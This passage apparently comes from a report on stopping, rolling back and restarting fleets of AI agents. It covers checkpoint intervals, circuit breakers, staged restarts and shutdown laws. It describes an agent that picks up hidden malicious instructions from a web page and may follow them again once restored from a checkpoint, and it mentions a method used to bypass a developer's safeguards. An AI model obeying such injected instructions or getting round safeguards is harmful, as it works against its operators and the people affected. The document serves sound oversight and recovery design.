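The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the work lost since the last save, which averages half an interval. The total is smallest when *n* = √(2*CM*). An agent in the example fleet has a false stop about every 1,000 actions. If a save takes as long as one action, the agent should save every 45 actions, or about once an hour, and it would lose about 4.5% of its time.

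Rolling back shared data can destroy other agents' work. If 20 agents share a database and the company rolls it back half an hour to undo one agent's mistakes, it also erases nearly 400 actions by the other 19. If the company recorded which agent made each change, it could reverse only the bad changes, unless later work depended on them.

Restoring the agent itself can also restore what caused the harm. For example, if the agent did harm because it read a web page with hidden malicious instructions, a checkpoint saved after that contains the instructions, and the agent may follow them again. The company should go back to a checkpoint from before the agent read the page, even if that loses more work.

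A rollback can't recall a payment or an email, but the company can delay such actions so that a stop can cancel them before they take effect. If the fleet had OpenAI's two 30-minute targets, one for alerting and one for pausing, the company might hold each payment for an hour while the agent continued with other work. If 2% of the fleet's actions were payments, about 830 would be waiting at any moment, or fewer than one per agent. The delay is useless if nothing raises an alarm within the hour, and some payments are too urgent to wait. For most payments, though, an hour's delay is much less disruptive than stopping the agent for an hour.

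### Restarting with a software circuit breaker

Software engineers have their own version of reclosing, which they call a circuit breaker. It sits between a program and a service that the program uses, and it has three states:

- **Closed:** Requests go through, and the circuit breaker counts failures.
- **Open:** After too many failures, it refuses every request immediately, which gives the service time to recover.
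- **Half-open:** After a set wait, it lets a few requests through as a test. If they succeed, it closes. If they fail, it opens again.

Automatic reclosing reconnects the whole power line at once, but a half-open software circuit breaker can test a service with a small part of its traffic. The basic software breaker has no lockout, so it will keep testing a broken service forever. If each test could do harm, as a repeated payment could, the company should add a lockout after perhaps three failed tests and page a person.

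The half-open state is also a good model for restarting agents after a mass stop. If all 1,000 agents restart together and each sends one request, a monitor that reviews 20 a second needs 50 seconds to answer them all. In the earlier example, requests expire after 40 seconds, so the restart could set off another retry storm. The company could instead release 10 agents first and watch them for ten minutes, as with a staged update. If all goes well, it can release the rest in groups of 100, each of which adds five seconds of work for the monitor.

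Recovery components that work on their own can still fail in combination. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring*, guidance for companies that run agents, warns that developers often build recovery logic one component at a time and never test the components together. Operators therefore need to test the fleet's checkpoints, recovery program and circuit breakers together, in a rehearsal that includes a stop in the middle of a transfer.

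### Laws on ordering a shutdown

Laws on stopping AI include little about what should happen afterwards. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. The European Union's AI Act requires a stop procedure for high-risk systems that brings them "to a halt in a safe state", but Perez notes that such rules rarely specify what counts as safe.

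Perez's simplest example of a harmful stop is an escalator, where anyone can press the emergency button and an unnecessary press can injure the riders. Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 left after screening. This is some evidence that missed stops are common. It is little evidence of how much harm false stops do, because a collection of harms caused by AI would tend to leave out harms caused by switching it off.

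A partial stop can become a full one. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. British load shedding has a similar limitation. Its relays disconnect whole areas and generally can't spare a single site, which is how Newcastle airport lost power in 2019. A method of bypassing Anthropic's safeguards had prompted the order. Anthropic trained a classifier to block that method, then restored access in stages. Perez points out that current rules on stopping AI include almost nothing on this kind of structured reopening.

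California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely and to consider, as appropriate, the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Under the text that Lieu posted, the operator would have to be able to cut off individual accounts as well as shut down the whole system. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider requiring milder measures too, including slowing a system down, disabling one capability, and moving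 work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but not when issuing emergency orders. An order after a serious incident may require action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which concerns the danger from the AI system, not the danger from stopping it. A Secretary could still take infrastructure into account, and probably would.

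The bill also makes a mistaken order slow to correct. The operator has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary then has five days to answer. The order stays in force during that time, and if the Secretary doesn't answer, the request counts as refused. The operator can then go to court. The bill sets no conditions for restarting a system once the danger has passed. Few operators would risk restarting early, because defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

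In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. The bill might not cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and the breach began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

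An order against a model's provider would also stop customers who had done nothing wrong. If the example fleet ran on that model, a week's wait for reconsideration would delay seven million actions. An earlier version of the model could take over some of the work, as long as it didn't share the problem that led to the order. For the rest, AWS advises companies to give staff written procedures that they have rehearsed and can carry out without agents. Staff should also be able to reach the procedures without an agent.
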